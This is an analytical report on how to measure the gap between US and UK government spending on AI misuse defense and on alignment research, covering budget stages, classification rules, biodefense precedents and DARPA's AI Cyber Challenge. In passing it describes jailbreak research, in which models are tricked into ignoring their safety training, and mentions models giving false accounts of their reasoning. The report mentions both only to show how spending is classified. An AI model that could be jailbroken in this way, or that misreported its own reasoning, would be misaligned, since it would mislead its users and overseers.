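# Measuring the gap between government spending on AI misuse defenses and on alignment research

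## What is being compared, and how public money is recorded

Governments pay for protection against two dangers from artificial intelligence (AI). One is misuse, in which people use AI to do deliberate harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack or making a pathogen. The other is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions in ways people cannot stop or correct. How large is the gap between government spending on the two, and can public figures show it? The United States and the United Kingdom publish the most usable figures, so most of the evidence comes from those two countries.

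Misuse and loss of control differ in whose intention causes the harm. In a case of misuse, the AI system may be working exactly as its makers built it when it helps someone with an attack. In a case of loss of control, the harm can happen without anyone wanting it. Some cases involve both. If a criminal directs an AI agent to break into one company and the agent goes on to break into ten others that the criminal never chose, the first break-in is misuse and the rest look more like loss of control.

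Misuse defense is public spending meant to prevent, detect or limit harm from AI misuse. An example is the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest in which the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) paid teams to build AI systems that find and repair flaws in software. Alignment research is research on making AI systems pursue what people intend and on checking that they do. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* describes a fund for such research, which awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round. Companies and charities pay into the fund alongside several governments, so not all of its money is public.

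Spending on misuse defense covers everything from research to equipment, stockpiles and the salaries of people who respond to an attack, while spending on alignment covers only research. Some of the gap would exist even if governments worried equally about both dangers, because buying and storing equipment and supplies usually costs more than research.

Official documents also tend to use words other than "alignment". The US federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) recommends that DARPA lead a program on "AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness". Interpretability is the study of why a model produces the output it does, and adversarial robustness is resistance to inputs designed to make a system fail. Much of this is alignment research, or close to it, though the stated reason for it is that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defense and national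 security. The word "alignment" appears only elsewhere in the plan, where officials are to test Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points". A keyword search for alignment spending would find the tests of Chinese models and miss the DARPA program, which is one reason why sorting programs requires explicit rules.

The DARPA recommendation is also limited as evidence because it has no sum of money attached. A government can announce a program years before paying for it, and even when sums are given, they can mean quite different things.

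### The stages of a US budget figure

A US budget figure normally belongs to one of four stages. The first is the president's annual request to Congress, which combines what the agencies have asked for and what the White House is willing to support. Saturno (2023) stresses in *Introduction to the Federal Budget Process* that this is only a request, though it often influences what Congress does.

An authorization is a law that creates or continues a program and sets its terms. It may name an amount, typically with the phrase "there is authorized to be appropriated". For most programs that phrase provides no money, and the Congressional Budget Office, which supplies Congress with budget analysis, explains that the funding must come in a later law. The exception is mandatory spending, such as Social Security, where the authorizing law can release the money. Congress does not have to fund what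 it has authorized. Saturno notes that when Congress provides more than the authorized amount, or funds something it never authorized, agencies can generally still spend the money.

The appropriation is the law that provides funds. It gives an agency budget authority, the legal power to commit money to a stated purpose. The agency then makes an obligation, a binding commitment such as a signed contract or an awarded grant. Payment comes later, and budget officials record it separately as an outlay.

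In a hypothetical example, a law authorizes $60 million in a given year for a program that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The president requests $40 million, and Congress appropriates $30 million. The agency hires slowly and by the end of the year has signed contracts worth only $22 million. A news story could give any of these figures as the program's budget, but only the last, the obligated sum, is money the agency has committed to pay. If a second program had the same history, comparing the first program's authorized sum with the second's obligated sum would make the first look nearly three times as large.

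The wording of the appropriation determines what happens to the missing $8 million. One-year money lapses if the agency has not obligated it by the end of the fiscal year. Congress can also provide money that stays available for several years, or "no-year" money that stays available until the agency has used it up. In those cases the $8 million may appear in next year's obligations, and the program will seem to have grown even though Congress gave it nothing new.

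Obligations come closest to what a government does, so they would be the best basis for a comparison if the data were not published so late. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a background paper for a July 2026 hearing, uses federal data on research obligations to universities. The newest edition of that data came out in May 2026 and covered fiscal year 2024. Figures that old leave out a good deal in a field where whole programs have started since then. Appropriations are the practical compromise because they are binding and reasonably recent.

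Small programs are hard to see in appropriations laws. The basic unit of these laws is the account, a single paragraph that often covers an agency's entire operating expenses. Saturno explains that the split among activities usually appears elsewhere, mainly in the committee reports that accompany the bills. For example, the main research account of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), received $1,249.2 million for fiscal 2026. According to the House Science Committee, AI-related activities within one of that account's programs came to $56.0 million, less than a twentieth of the account.

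The categories inside an account can also change from year to year. NIST used to divide its main research account into three parts, but its fiscal 2027 request divides it into seven new ones. Its budget document includes a table for converting between the two schemes. Without such a table, readers could mistake a budget line that moved to a different category for one that was added or cut.

Agency totals can also mislead as a sign of official interest in AI, especially when one figure is a request and the other an appropriation. The president requested $853.9 million for NIST in fiscal 2027, less than half the $1,847.1 million that Congress provided for 2026, yet funding for AI-related activities would rise from $56.0 million to $73.0 million. About two-thirds of the drop in the total comes from one-time projects that Congress had directed NIST to fund in 2026 and that the request leaves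 out.

Some requests also leave large sums outside the main figure. *Appropriations Watch*, a tracker run by the nonprofit Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, lists a fiscal 2027 defense request of $1.154 trillion. According to a footnote, the administration wants another $350 billion through reconciliation, a separate procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by simple majority. A program's share of "the defense request" therefore depends on whether the total includes that $350 billion.

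### Fiscal years, multi-year totals and inflation

The US government's fiscal year runs from October 1 to September 30 and is named for the calendar year in which it ends, so fiscal year 2027 began on October 1, 2026. The UK government's financial year runs from April 1 to March 31 and is named for both calendar years, as in 2026–27. The first half of US fiscal 2027 therefore falls in the UK's 2026–27 and the second half in 2027–28. The choice of which UK year to compare with which US year hardly matters for a program with a steady budget, but it can change the result considerably for one whose budget doubles from one year to the next.

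Multi-year totals cause larger errors. Governments like to announce them because £100 million over five years sounds better than £20 million a year. Comparing the announced total with another program's yearly budget makes the first program look five times its real size. Dividing by the number of years helps, but it assumes even spending. New programs tend to spend slowly at first, while they hire staff and review their first grants, and prize contests may pay out most of their money in the final year. The Alignment Project's £27 million is a total for a round of grants, not the fund's yearly budget.

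A sum in current dollars is the amount budgeted at the time, while an inflation-adjusted sum restates it in the prices of a chosen year. The House Science Committee labels its tables "current dollars", and budget documents generally do the same. If a program receives $100 million one year and $102 million the next while prices rise by 3 percent, its funding has grown in current dollars but shrunk to about $99 million in the first year's prices. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *2026 Appropriations Must Protect Against Further Partisan Cuts* reports that the Senate's modest increases for non-defense programs in fiscal 2026 mostly would not have kept up with inflation.

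Inflation and exchange rates do not affect the ratio of misuse defense spending to alignment research spending when both sums come from the same country and year, because each adjustment multiplies both sums by the same number. Inflation does matter when measuring whether spending on one side has grown over time, and exchange rates matter when adding British pounds to American dollars.

### Where the fiscal 2027 budget stands

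As of early December 2026, two months into fiscal year 2027, the US government has no full-year budget. The president's request came out in April. Congress normally turns a request into law through 12 appropriations bills, and several of them contain money relevant to AI. The Commerce, Justice and Science bill funds NIST and the National Science Foundation, the main federal funder of university computer science. The Defense bill funds DARPA, the Homeland Security bill funds the civilian cybersecurity agency, and the Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education bill funds much of the biodefense budget.

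The House moved much faster than the Senate on the fiscal 2027 appropriations bills. American Action Forum's *A FY 2027 Appropriations Progress Report* records that by the middle of the year, the House Appropriations Committee had finished with all 12 bills and the full House had passed two. Those two were the bills for agriculture and for military construction and veterans, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, so neither holds much of the AI money. The House committee had approved the Commerce, Justice and Science bill on May 13, by 32 votes to 28. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) did not release the text of its last five bills, including Defense and the health bill, until November 16.

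In the meantime, Congress passed a continuing resolution, a stopgap that keeps agencies running when the regular spending bills are late. President Trump signed it on September 2, and it extends existing spending through December 11, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump signs bill to avert government shutdown before midterm elections*. A second stopgap is the most likely next step. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) quotes Senator Mike Rounds, a member of the appropriations committee, who expected an extension "until sometime in February or March". The White House has reportedly suggested March 31, which would keep the old spending levels in place for the first half of the fiscal year.

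A stopgap funding law delays the new figures and can also restrict what agencies fund. The Congressional Research Service's *Continuing Resolutions* explains that such laws usually provide money at a rate, typically based on the previous year, and usually bar agencies from using it for activities that had no funding that year. Congress can make exceptions, known as anomalies, for particular programs. Without one, an AI program that first appears in the 2027 request generally cannot begin, and an existing program is not assured of its proposed increase. The extra $17 million for AI-related activities at NIST is one such increase.

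Fiscal 2026 is the latest year with a full set of regular appropriations. Congress completed that set at the end of April 2026, seven months into the fiscal year, when it passed the Homeland Security bill. Any 2027 figure comes from the president's request or from a bill that has not become law, and the House, the Senate and the White House may each propose a different amount for the same program.

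## How a budget line is assigned to misuse defense or to alignment

After identifying a sum's budget stage and fiscal year, an analyst still has to decide whether to count it as misuse defense or alignment. Budget documents rarely make this clear. The analyst can go by a program's official purpose, the work its staff do, or the harm it would reduce, but these can lead to different classifications.

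### Purpose, work and harm

The purpose test classifies a budget line by the reason that a law, budget request or call for proposals gives for the money. It is the easiest test to check, because two people reading the same document will usually agree on the stated aim. But officials choose their words partly for political reasons. Both the American and the British AI institutes have dropped "safety" from their names. Someone sorting programs by title alone might have stopped counting both institutes as alignment, even if their research had not changed.

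The work test classifies a budget line by the work it pays for. A project that studies why a language model gives false accounts of its own reasoning counts as alignment research under this test, even when the grant comes from a cybersecurity office. A budget line doesn't provide enough detail to apply the test, so it also requires sources such as grant abstracts, contract descriptions or published results. Nobody outside the government can apply it to classified programs.

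The harm test classifies a program by which danger would shrink if the program succeeded. This is probably what most people care about, but it has to be forecast from little evidence. The evidence is thin even in biodefense, which has a much longer record than work on AI risks. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) cites projected US health security spending of almost $13 billion for that year, but reports no known quantitative assessment of how such spending had reduced the chances of bioterrorism, biowarfare or natural pandemics. The harm test is also too broad. Spare hospital beds would save lives after an attack with an AI-designed virus, so by this test alone hospital construction would count as misuse defense.

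The tests give different results for research on resistance to adversarial attack. A hypothetical university project makes language models harder to "jailbreak", or trick into ignoring their safety training. The grant's stated purpose is "secure and trustworthy AI", which could describe either category. The researchers look for inputs that make a model stop behaving as its developers intended, then retrain it. By the work test, that is alignment research. But the harm comes mostly from people who misuse the model, for example by jailbreaking it to get instructions for making a toxin, so the harm test points to misuse defense.

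Suppose the same researchers use the same mathematics to keep a military image-recognition system from mistaking a tank for a truck when the enemy has painted a pattern on the tank. The stated purpose is national defense. This project belongs on neither side under the harm test, because the enemy is attacking an AI system rather than using one to do harm, and people can still stop or correct the system. A budget category called "adversarial robustness" could easily contain both projects, so assigning the whole category to one side would be a mistake.

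No test works for every program, but it is sensible to apply them in a certain order. Stated purpose comes first because readers can check it. If the purpose is vague or covers several things, descriptions of the work can show how to divide the budget between misuse defense and alignment. The harm test is best kept for programs that officially have nothing to do with AI, and anyone who uses it should report the result separately.

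### Dedicated, shared and general spending

Dedicated spending is money whose only stated purpose is AI misuse defense or alignment research. The Alignment Project, the fund described earlier, is a clear example of dedicated alignment spending.

Shared spending is money for a program that serves misuse defense or alignment along with other purposes. One example is funding for a government institute that tests AI models both for their usefulness to attackers and for signs that they deceive their users. Another is funding for a university grant program on general AI reliability, because only some of its projects are alignment research.

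General spending is money for a wider program, such as a vaccine stockpile, that the government created for other reasons but that would also help against AI misuse. It qualifies only under the harm test.

A program's class can depend on how much detail the government gives about its spending. For example, a cybersecurity agency that predates concern about AI may now have one team defending against AI-assisted attacks. If the agency publishes the team's budget, that sum is dedicated spending. If it publishes only the budget of the office that houses the team, that sum is shared spending. If it publishes only the agency total, that sum is for a large general program that includes an unknown amount of misuse defense.

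General spending falls almost entirely on the misuse side. Governments were defending against germs and hackers long before modern AI, and a vaccine works the same way whoever designed the pathogen. Loss of control has no comparable stock of older defenses. The nearest equivalent is probably basic computer science, some of which happens to help alignment researchers. Counting vaccine stockpiles but not basic computer science applies a looser rule to misuse defense than to alignment, which makes the gap look larger. It is fairer to compare only dedicated spending first, then add general spending to both sides.

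### Calculating the ratio

An attribution share is the fraction of a program's budget that counts toward one side. With shares for every program, the ratio of misuse defense to alignment research is:

R = (m₁B₁ + m₂B₂ + … + mₙBₙ) ÷ (a₁B₁ + a₂B₂ + … + aₙBₙ)

For each program, B is the budget, m is the share of it that goes to misuse defense, and a is the share that goes to alignment research. A program dedicated to one purpose has a share of 1 for that purpose and 0 for the other. For a shared program, m and a may add up to less than 1, because some of the money may serve neither purpose. They cannot add up to more than 1, because that would count some of the money twice.

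That limit is appropriate because R measures money, and the government paid for the jailbreak project only once. Splitting the project's budget in half would be a problem if R measured protection, because the project may reduce both dangers, and each benefit would then look smaller than it is.

Suppose a government spends $40 million on defending software against AI-assisted attacks, $10 million on alignment grants, $20 million on an institute that tests models for both misuse risks and misalignment, and $1 billion on a vaccine stockpile. The first two programs each serve only one purpose, so their shares are fixed, but the shares for the institute and the stockpile are matters of judgment. The table gives R for several choices of those shares.

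| Share of stockpile counted as misuse defense | Institute counted as all alignment | Institute split evenly | Institute counted as all misuse defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.3 | 2.5 | 6.0 |
| 1% | 1.7 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| 10% | 4.7 | 7.5 | 16.0 |
| 100% | 34.7 | 52.5 | 106.0 |

If the institute's budget is split evenly between the two categories and none of the stockpile is counted, misuse defense comes to $50 million and alignment research to $20 million, a ratio of 2.5. Counting a tenth of the stockpile as misuse defense raises the ratio to 7.5, although government spending is the same in both cases.

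The stockpile matters because it is so large. Each percentage point of it is worth $10 million, as much as the whole alignment grant fund. The institute accounts for only about 2 percent of the money in the example, but with the stockpile left out, the way its budget is divided between the two categories can by itself move the ratio from 1.3 to 6.0. The alignment total is so small that adding or removing $20 million changes it a great deal. In real budgets too, a small institute that works on both dangers may need to be classified as carefully as a program fifty times its size.

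### How analysts counted biodefense spending

Biodefense analysts have faced the same sorting problem for years. After the September 11 and anthrax attacks of 2001, the US government put large sums into biodefense across many agencies. Analysts published a yearly count of this funding, first in *Biosecurity and Bioterrorism* and later in its successor, *Health Security*.

*Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014* (Sell and Watson, 2013), the tenth article in the series, draws on agencies' budget documents and personal contact with agency staff for its figures. It excludes programs that dealt only with pandemic flu, military protection programs with no civilian use, and disaster programs whose descriptions did not mention biodefense. It then divides the remaining programs into two groups.

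One group included programs that focused entirely on preventing, preparing for or limiting deliberate biological threats to civilians, such as BioWatch, a Department of Homeland Security program for detecting biological agents early. The other group included programs that had wider goals and at least one major element specifically about biodefense. The Hospital Preparedness Program was in this group because it helps hospitals handle a surge of patients from many kinds of disaster.

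The two groups correspond closely to dedicated and shared spending, but a program's class depends on the subject of the study. The Strategic National Stockpile, the federal reserve of emergency medical supplies, was in the group with wider goals, so it is shared spending in a study of biodefense. In a study of AI misuse, it is general spending because nobody created it with AI in mind.

By this count, the president's budget for fiscal 2014 contained $6.69 billion for civilian biodefense. Programs solely for biodefense made up $835 million of that, and programs with wider goals made up the other $5.86 billion, or 88 percent. The broad total, which includes both kinds of program, is therefore eight times the strict total, which includes only the first. The difference was larger at the Department of Health and Human Services, where programs solely for biodefense received $255 million of $4.1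 billion. From fiscal 2001 to 2014, the strict total was $13.89 billion and the broad total was $78.83 billion.

Sell and Watson counted the full budget of a program with wider goals in the broad total and none of it in the strict total, so its attribution share was either 1 or 0 rather than an estimated percentage. The resulting range is very wide, but anyone who disagrees about a particular program can move it from one group to the other and recalculate the totals.

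The strict total also rose from $615 million in fiscal 2008 to $2,783 million in 2009, then fell to $435 million in 2010. Almost all of the increase came from a single appropriation of $2,175 million for Project BioShield, which buys medical countermeasures. Sell and Watson point out that the government meant this money to last from 2009 to 2013. BioShield makes up about 42 percent of the strict total for the whole period. A comparison of dedicated AI programs could have the same problem, because there are few of them and one large award can dominate a year's total.

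They also report that some biodefense programs had merged with other budget lines and could no longer be distinguished, which made biodefense funding look higher than it was. If a government merged a dedicated AI program into a larger budget line, the program would be counted as shared spending. The strict total would then fall and the broad total would rise, even if the work stayed the same.

The series later widened its subject from biodefense to health security, which also covers chemical, nuclear and natural threats. Watson and Watson (2017), in *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs*, put health security funding for fiscal 2017 at about $12.9 billion. Around 13 percent was for biosecurity programs against bioterrorism, and more than half was for programs that strengthen preparedness broadly. They complained that neither Congress nor the White House budget office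 officially tracked this spending as a whole, and recommended that agencies label the relevant programs when drawing up their annual budgets.

The count continued through at least fiscal 2019. That year's edition, *Federal funding for health security in FY2019* (Watson, 2018), also updated the figures for actual funding from 2010 through 2017. A similar count for AI would need the same kind of updates, since many of the first figures available will be budget requests.

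Congress eventually demanded an official count, but only for biodefense. The Office of Management and Budget's *Report to Congress on Biodefense Activities* (2023) used a finer method than Sell and Watson's. Agencies listed every program that advanced the goals of the national biodefense strategy and estimated the biodefense share of any program that also had other purposes. The office then sorted this money by function, such as prevention or response, and split it equally when a program served several functions. A program with $30 million of biodefense money and three functions would add $10 million to each, even if nearly all of the money went to one.

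The fiscal 2023 request totaled $11.3 billion across 16 departments and agencies, excluding classified programs and a separate five-year proposal. About a quarter of that, $2.9 billion, did not fit any of the functions. The Office of Management and Budget conceded that its categories were dated, overlapped and did not match the way agencies budget. It also published the totals without the percentages behind them, so outsiders cannot test how much an overly generous agency estimate would change the total. Sell and Watson's method is cruder but is the better model in that respect. A count of AI spending could also use percentages, but it should list them for each program.

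### What the official US table of AI research can show

The US government also publishes a crosscut of its computing research, a table that adds up spending on one subject across many agencies. The latest edition, the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), came out in May 2026 to accompany the fiscal 2026 budget request. Agencies sort their research into 12 categories, two of which look useful for comparing misuse defense with alignment.

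| US federal research, $ millions | 2024 (actual) | 2025 (estimated) | 2026 (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 2,237.0 | 2,357.4 | 1,834.0 |
| Cybersecurity and privacy | 745.9 | 833.8 | 502.9 |
| AI-related part of cybersecurity and privacy | 151.1 | 199.9 | 65.6 |

The 2024 and 2025 columns reflect money that Congress provided, but the 2026 column shows the president's request, even though Congress had finished the 2026 appropriations by the time the supplement appeared. The National Science and Technology Council notes that actual funding tends to exceed requests in high-priority fields. Some of the drop shown for 2026 may therefore not reflect an actual fall in funding.

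The crosscut assigns each program's full budget to the category that matches its main focus. Agencies then estimate how much of the research in the 11 categories other than AI is also AI research, and a separate table lists those amounts. NITRD, the federal program that coordinates this research, has called spending in the AI category "Core AI" and AI spending in the other categories "AI Crosscut". The 2026 request includes $1,834.0 million for Core AI and $988.8 million for AI Crosscut, a total of just over $2.8 billion.

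None of the 12 categories is for alignment. The closest match is a heading within the AI category, "Security and resilience of AI systems". It covers research on making AI systems easier to interpret, control and steer, most of which would count as alignment research. It also covers "countering AI-driven cyber threats", which is misuse defense, and protection against data exposure and the manipulation of models, which could count as either or neither. The supplement gives amounts by agency and category but not by heading, so the alignment share of the AI category can't be determined from it.

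That uncertainty is large enough to reverse the comparison. Suppose that in 2025 misuse defense consisted of all the AI-related cybersecurity research and nothing else. It then received more than eight times as much money as alignment research if 1 percent of the AI category was alignment research, but slightly less if 10 percent was.

The first assumption is doubtful because the supplement defines the AI-related part of a program as the part that "directly supports or advances AI capabilities". A project that uses machine learning to spot ordinary computer viruses would qualify, even though it isn't misuse defense. A project that trains hospital staff to recognize AI-written scam messages is misuse defense but might not qualify, because it does not advance AI. The $199.9 million for 2025 therefore measures AI research within cybersecurity, which overlaps with misuse defense to an unknown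 degree.

The table of AI-related amounts also has no row for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and the Pentagon's row does not cover it. DARPA reports cybersecurity research of $185.4 million in 2024, $261.9 million in 2025 and $195.6 million proposed for 2026. Its amounts for 2025 and 2026 are the largest of any agency listed. If half of DARPA's proposed cybersecurity research for 2026 was AI-related, the government-wide figure would rise from $65.6 million to about $163 million.

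DARPA may file its AI-based security projects under AI, a category in which it reports $241.8 million for 2026. If so, the crosscut includes the funding for these projects, but in the category where a reader would look for alignment research.

The agencies that do report AI-related amounts seem to judge them very differently. In the 2026 request, the Department of Homeland Security counts 84 percent of its cybersecurity research as AI-related, and the Department of Energy counts exactly half. The Pentagon, excluding DARPA, counts 1.5 percent, down from 14 percent the year before. Some of this variation must reflect real differences in what the agencies study. But the supplement does not explain how the agencies made their estimates, and the Department of Energy's figure could well come from a rule of thumb.

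A single agency can also account for much of a change in the total. Government-wide funding for AI-related cybersecurity research falls by $134.3 million between 2025 and the 2026 request. Nearly half of the drop comes from the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health, which reports $65.9 million in 2025 and nothing in 2026. Reading the fall as a general retreat from AI security would therefore give a lot of weight to one agency.

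An agency's own budget documents do not clarify the crosscut. The National Science Foundation (NSF) publishes a separate AI total, but *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a chapter of its fiscal 2026 request, notes in a footnote that the funding may overlap with other topics and programs. An NSF summary table lists AI beside biotechnology, advanced manufacturing and advanced wireless. A grant for designing proteins with AI could appear under both AI and biotechnology, so adding up the topics may count some money twice.

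The chapter does not list alignment research separately either. It names the "explainability and robustness of AI-based decision-making" and "the interplay of AI and cybersecurity" among many areas that NSF will support, but gives no sum for any of them.

Whether NSF's AI funding would rise or fall depends on whether one uses NSF's own total or the crosscut. NSF reports $635.65 million for 2024 and a request of $655.23 million for 2026, an increase of 3 percent. In the crosscut, NSF's AI research and the AI-related parts of its other research add up to $824.9 million for 2024 and $516.7 million for 2026, a cut of 37 percent. One-time supplemental money in the crosscut's 2024 figure explains only a little of this. The two totals for 2024 differ by $189 million, which is more than the crosscut lists for all AI-related cybersecurity research that year.

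## AI programs for cyber defense

The AI Cyber Challenge, DARPA's contest for AI systems that repair software, is a useful first program to classify because its organizers published detailed information about it, including computing costs. The most widely quoted figures are for prizes, which were only part of the contest's cost to the government.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA launched the two-year contest in August 2023 (DARPA, 2023). Teams built systems that search source code for vulnerabilities, meaning flaws an attacker could exploit, and write patches to fix them without human help. The systems worked on open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse and which runs in hospitals, power plants and utilities. Organizers planted flaws in real open-source projects, so they knew which flaws the systems should find. In the final, a patch counted three times as much as a discovery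 alone, and parts of the score shrank over time (DARPA, 2025).

The systems improved a great deal between the semifinal in August 2024 and the final in 2025. In the semifinal they found 22 of 59 planted flaws (37 percent) and patched 15. In the final they found 54 and patched 43, but the published percentages differ because the number of planted flaws was later corrected. In *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*, program manager Andrew Carney counted 70 planted flaws, which gives 77 percent found and 61 percent patched. The competition's administrator later corrected the count to 63, and DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) now gives 86 percent found and 68 percent patched. These percentages combine the results of seven teams, so they don't mean that any one system found 86 percent of the flaws. The teams also found 18 flaws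 that had not been planted, and wrote 11 patches for such flaws.

The planned prizes came to $29.5 million over two years, including $7 million for small businesses in the opening phase, according to DARPA's *AIxCC*. The final accounted for $8.5 million: $4 million for first place, $3 million for second and $1.5 million for third. DARPA had therefore awarded about $21 million, or 71 percent of the total, before the final. Splitting the total evenly gives $14.75 million a year, nearly three-quarters more than the final paid out.

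At the final, DARPA and the contest's other government sponsor, the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), added $1.4 million for teams that get their tools into software used in critical infrastructure. Sabin (2025), in *New competition spawns a lifeline for critical infrastructure security*, reports that teams receive this money in stages as they show that infrastructure organizations are using the tools. The $1.4 million is therefore a maximum, and some of it may never be paid if hospitals and water systems don't use the tools.

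ARPA-H, which joined the contest in March 2024, also made a larger commitment. According to its *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*, it committed $20 million toward the prizes and toward bringing the technology into use. Some of that money went into the prizes, so adding all of it to the $29.5 million would count that part twice. Sabin, however, describes all of it as money for building on the teams' work and deploying it in health care, which would make adding the two sums look reasonable. Based on the published sums, the combined total could be anywhere from about $31 million, if nearly all of ARPA-H's money went into prizes, to just under $51 million, if nearly all of it paid for adoption.

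Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also contributed, each donating $350,000 in model credits for the final, or $50,000 per team. Those three companies and Microsoft had given smaller amounts of credit for the semifinal. Sabin reports a much higher figure, more than $1 million from each of the four companies. The three donations for the final add up to $1.05 million, so Sabin's figure may be a combined total mistaken for a contribution per company. The discrepancy doesn't affect a comparison of government spending, which should exclude company credits.

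### Prize money and program cost

The contest cost the government more than the prize total, because prizes don't pay the people who design the contest, build the infrastructure and check the entries. The prize total doesn't show how large this extra cost was. For the final, the organizers adapted 28 code repositories into 53 challenges, and they held three practice rounds before the scored round. According to Carney, computing and model use in the final round alone cost $359,000, which is small beside the prizes but doesn't include staff time.

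The justification books that DARPA sends to Congress with each budget request are the place to look for the full cost of the AI Cyber Challenge, because they are far more detailed than appropriations laws. For fiscal 2026, Forecast International's *DARPA's Advanced Technology Development and Commercialization* (2026) cites $25.0 million for an effort that pairs DARPA's researchers with business leaders and $32.5 million for another that draws up plans for bringing technologies to market. A budget that itemizes efforts of this size could well have a line for the challenge, which would be a better basis for comparison than any prize total.

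Figures for the next level up, the program element, are easier to find but much less useful, because this basic line of the defense research budget usually covers many separate efforts. HigherGov's *Information & Communications Technology*, an entry in a commercial database of government budgets, describes the element that probably contained the challenge. DARPA spent $317.9 million on that element in fiscal 2024, and Congress provided $364.8 million for 2025. One of the efforts listed, "AI-driven automated vulnerability discovery and remediation", matches the challenge closely, though the entry doesn't name the challenge or give a sum for it. The element also pays for work on quantum computers, forecasts of critical mineral markets and software for catching money launderers. The challenge's entire prize fund equals about 4 percent of the element's total for the two years.

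Tracking the element from year to year does not help much either. HigherGov puts the element's fiscal 2024 request at $333.0 million, but that request dates from March 2023, five months before the contest launched. For fiscal 2026, DARPA requested nothing for the element because the agency was moving the work into new ones.

HigherGov's *Advanced Enabling Technologies* lists a request of $345.6 million for one of the new elements, which covers cyber work, microelectronics and laser weapons. The element has a separate project for support costs such as contractor services and building security, so even a program's own budget line can omit part of what it costs to run. The Department of War's summary list of research funding for fiscal 2027, *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), again gives totals only for whole elements.

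The old element helps show whether DARPA files its AI-based security work under AI or under cybersecurity in the official crosscut of computing research. The element contained a project called "Cyber Security" and another on AI and human-machine partnership. DARPA put automated vulnerability discovery in the AI project, so it may well have filed the challenge under AI in the crosscut too.

The crosscut may also include ARPA-H's contribution to the challenge. For fiscal 2024, NITRD lists $20.0 million as the AI-related part of ARPA-H's cybersecurity research. ARPA-H committed the same amount to the challenge, which it joined halfway through that fiscal year. The link is still an inference, because the table doesn't name programs and two round figures could match by chance. The commitment also covers both prizes and later adoption work, so it might not all fall within a single year.

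The figures for later years are inconclusive. ARPA-H's entry for 2025 is more than three times its commitment to the challenge, so by then the agency must have been counting other work. The empty entry in the 2026 request would fit a contest that ended in August 2025. If the crosscut figure is the agency's contest money, adding it to the contest's announced funding counts the same $20 million twice.

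### Sorting the challenge and other cyber programs

The challenge is best classed as shared rather than dedicated spending, because defense against AI misuse is only one of its stated purposes. At the launch, DARPA presented it as protection for critical infrastructure against cyberattacks in general, and patching a flaw stops attackers from exploiting it whether or not they use AI. When the winners were announced, DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, did mention AI-assisted attackers, calling current methods of finding and fixing flaws slow and expensive, "especially as adversaries use AI to amplify their exploits".

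A looser rule could treat any AI system built to stop cyberattacks as misuse defense. The argument for it is that if AI lets attackers find flaws faster than people can fix them, automated repair is an obvious response, whatever the original announcement emphasized. This rule would count the challenge as dedicated spending, but it would also count machine-learning filters for ordinary computer viruses, and a fair comparison would then have to count general research on AI reliability as alignment research. The strict rule still requires choosing what share of the challenge's funding to attribute to misuse defense, and that share will be a guess. Counting half of the prize money gives about $7.4 million a year.

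ARPA-H's other security programs protect hospitals. One, DIGIHEALS, found serious flaws in a patient monitor widely used in hospitals in the United States, Europe and China, then found that the manufacturer's patches had introduced new flaws. According to ARPA-H's *Congressional Justification for Appropriations Committees* (2026), the program also built a prototype response system that a team of six to eight trained people used to bring a 20-bed emergency department back online 34 minutes after a ransomware attack. Another program, UPGRADE, is developing ways to automatically detect and neutralize threats to hospitals.

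Both programs count as general spending because ARPA-H describes them as protection against cyberattacks of any kind. The agency gives no budget for either one. It doesn't divide its money among research areas in advance, and its budget justification to Congress has a single line for the whole agency, $1.5 billion in fiscal 2026. The request for 2027 is $945 million, a cut of 37 percent. The White House requested the same amount for 2026, but Congress provided $1.5 billion.

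An appropriation is also a poor guide to when ARPA-H commits its money. The agency aims to obligate 60 percent of its discretionary funds within a year of receiving them, but in fiscal 2025 it obligated 6.9 percent.

The National Science Foundation is funding eight projects on the security of open-source software, at up to $1.5 million each for up to two years, or $12 million at most in total. Based on NSF's descriptions, only one is about using AI for defense, an Indiana University project on managing vulnerabilities in cloud computing software. The others include work on a medical records system and on the Tor Project's privacy tools. The program as a whole is general spending, and even under the looser rule, no more than $1.5 million of it would count as AI misuse defense.

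Military programs are harder to sort because the same organization may both attack and defend. DefenseScoop's *Cyber Command creates new AI program in fiscal 2026 budget* reports that US Cyber Command requested $5 million, out of a $1.3 billion research and development plan, to start a project specifically for AI. AI can help the command break into networks as well as protect them, so the project is shared spending at most, and someone who relied on its title would probably count too much of it.

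Most of the Pentagon's cyber spending has little to do with AI. For fiscal 2025, the department requested $7.4 billion for cybersecurity and $6.4 billion for operations in cyberspace, according to GovWin's *Defense IT and Cyberspace Activities FY 2025 Budget Highlights*. The cybersecurity request includes $1.3 billion for new encryption and $977 million for moving to "zero trust" networks, which keep checking users and devices after they have logged in. These measures would hinder all intruders, including those using AI, so this is general spending. The public figures are also incomplete because the department withholds all but basic details for 50 to 60 percent of its information technology budget, according to GovWin's *Defense FY 2026 IT and Cyberspace Activities Budget Highlights*.

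The budget of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the main civilian cyber defense agency, also counts as general spending. CISA helps protect government networks and works with the owners of critical infrastructure on a budget of roughly $3 billion. The table gives the main sums as yearly amounts, using the strict definition of the category.

| Program | Approximate yearly amount | Kind of figure | Class |
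|---|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge | $14.75 million | Planned prizes, averaged over two years | Shared |
| NSF open-source security awards | Up to $6 million | Maximum awards, spread over two years | General |
| Cyber Command AI project | $5 million | Fiscal 2026 request | Shared at most |
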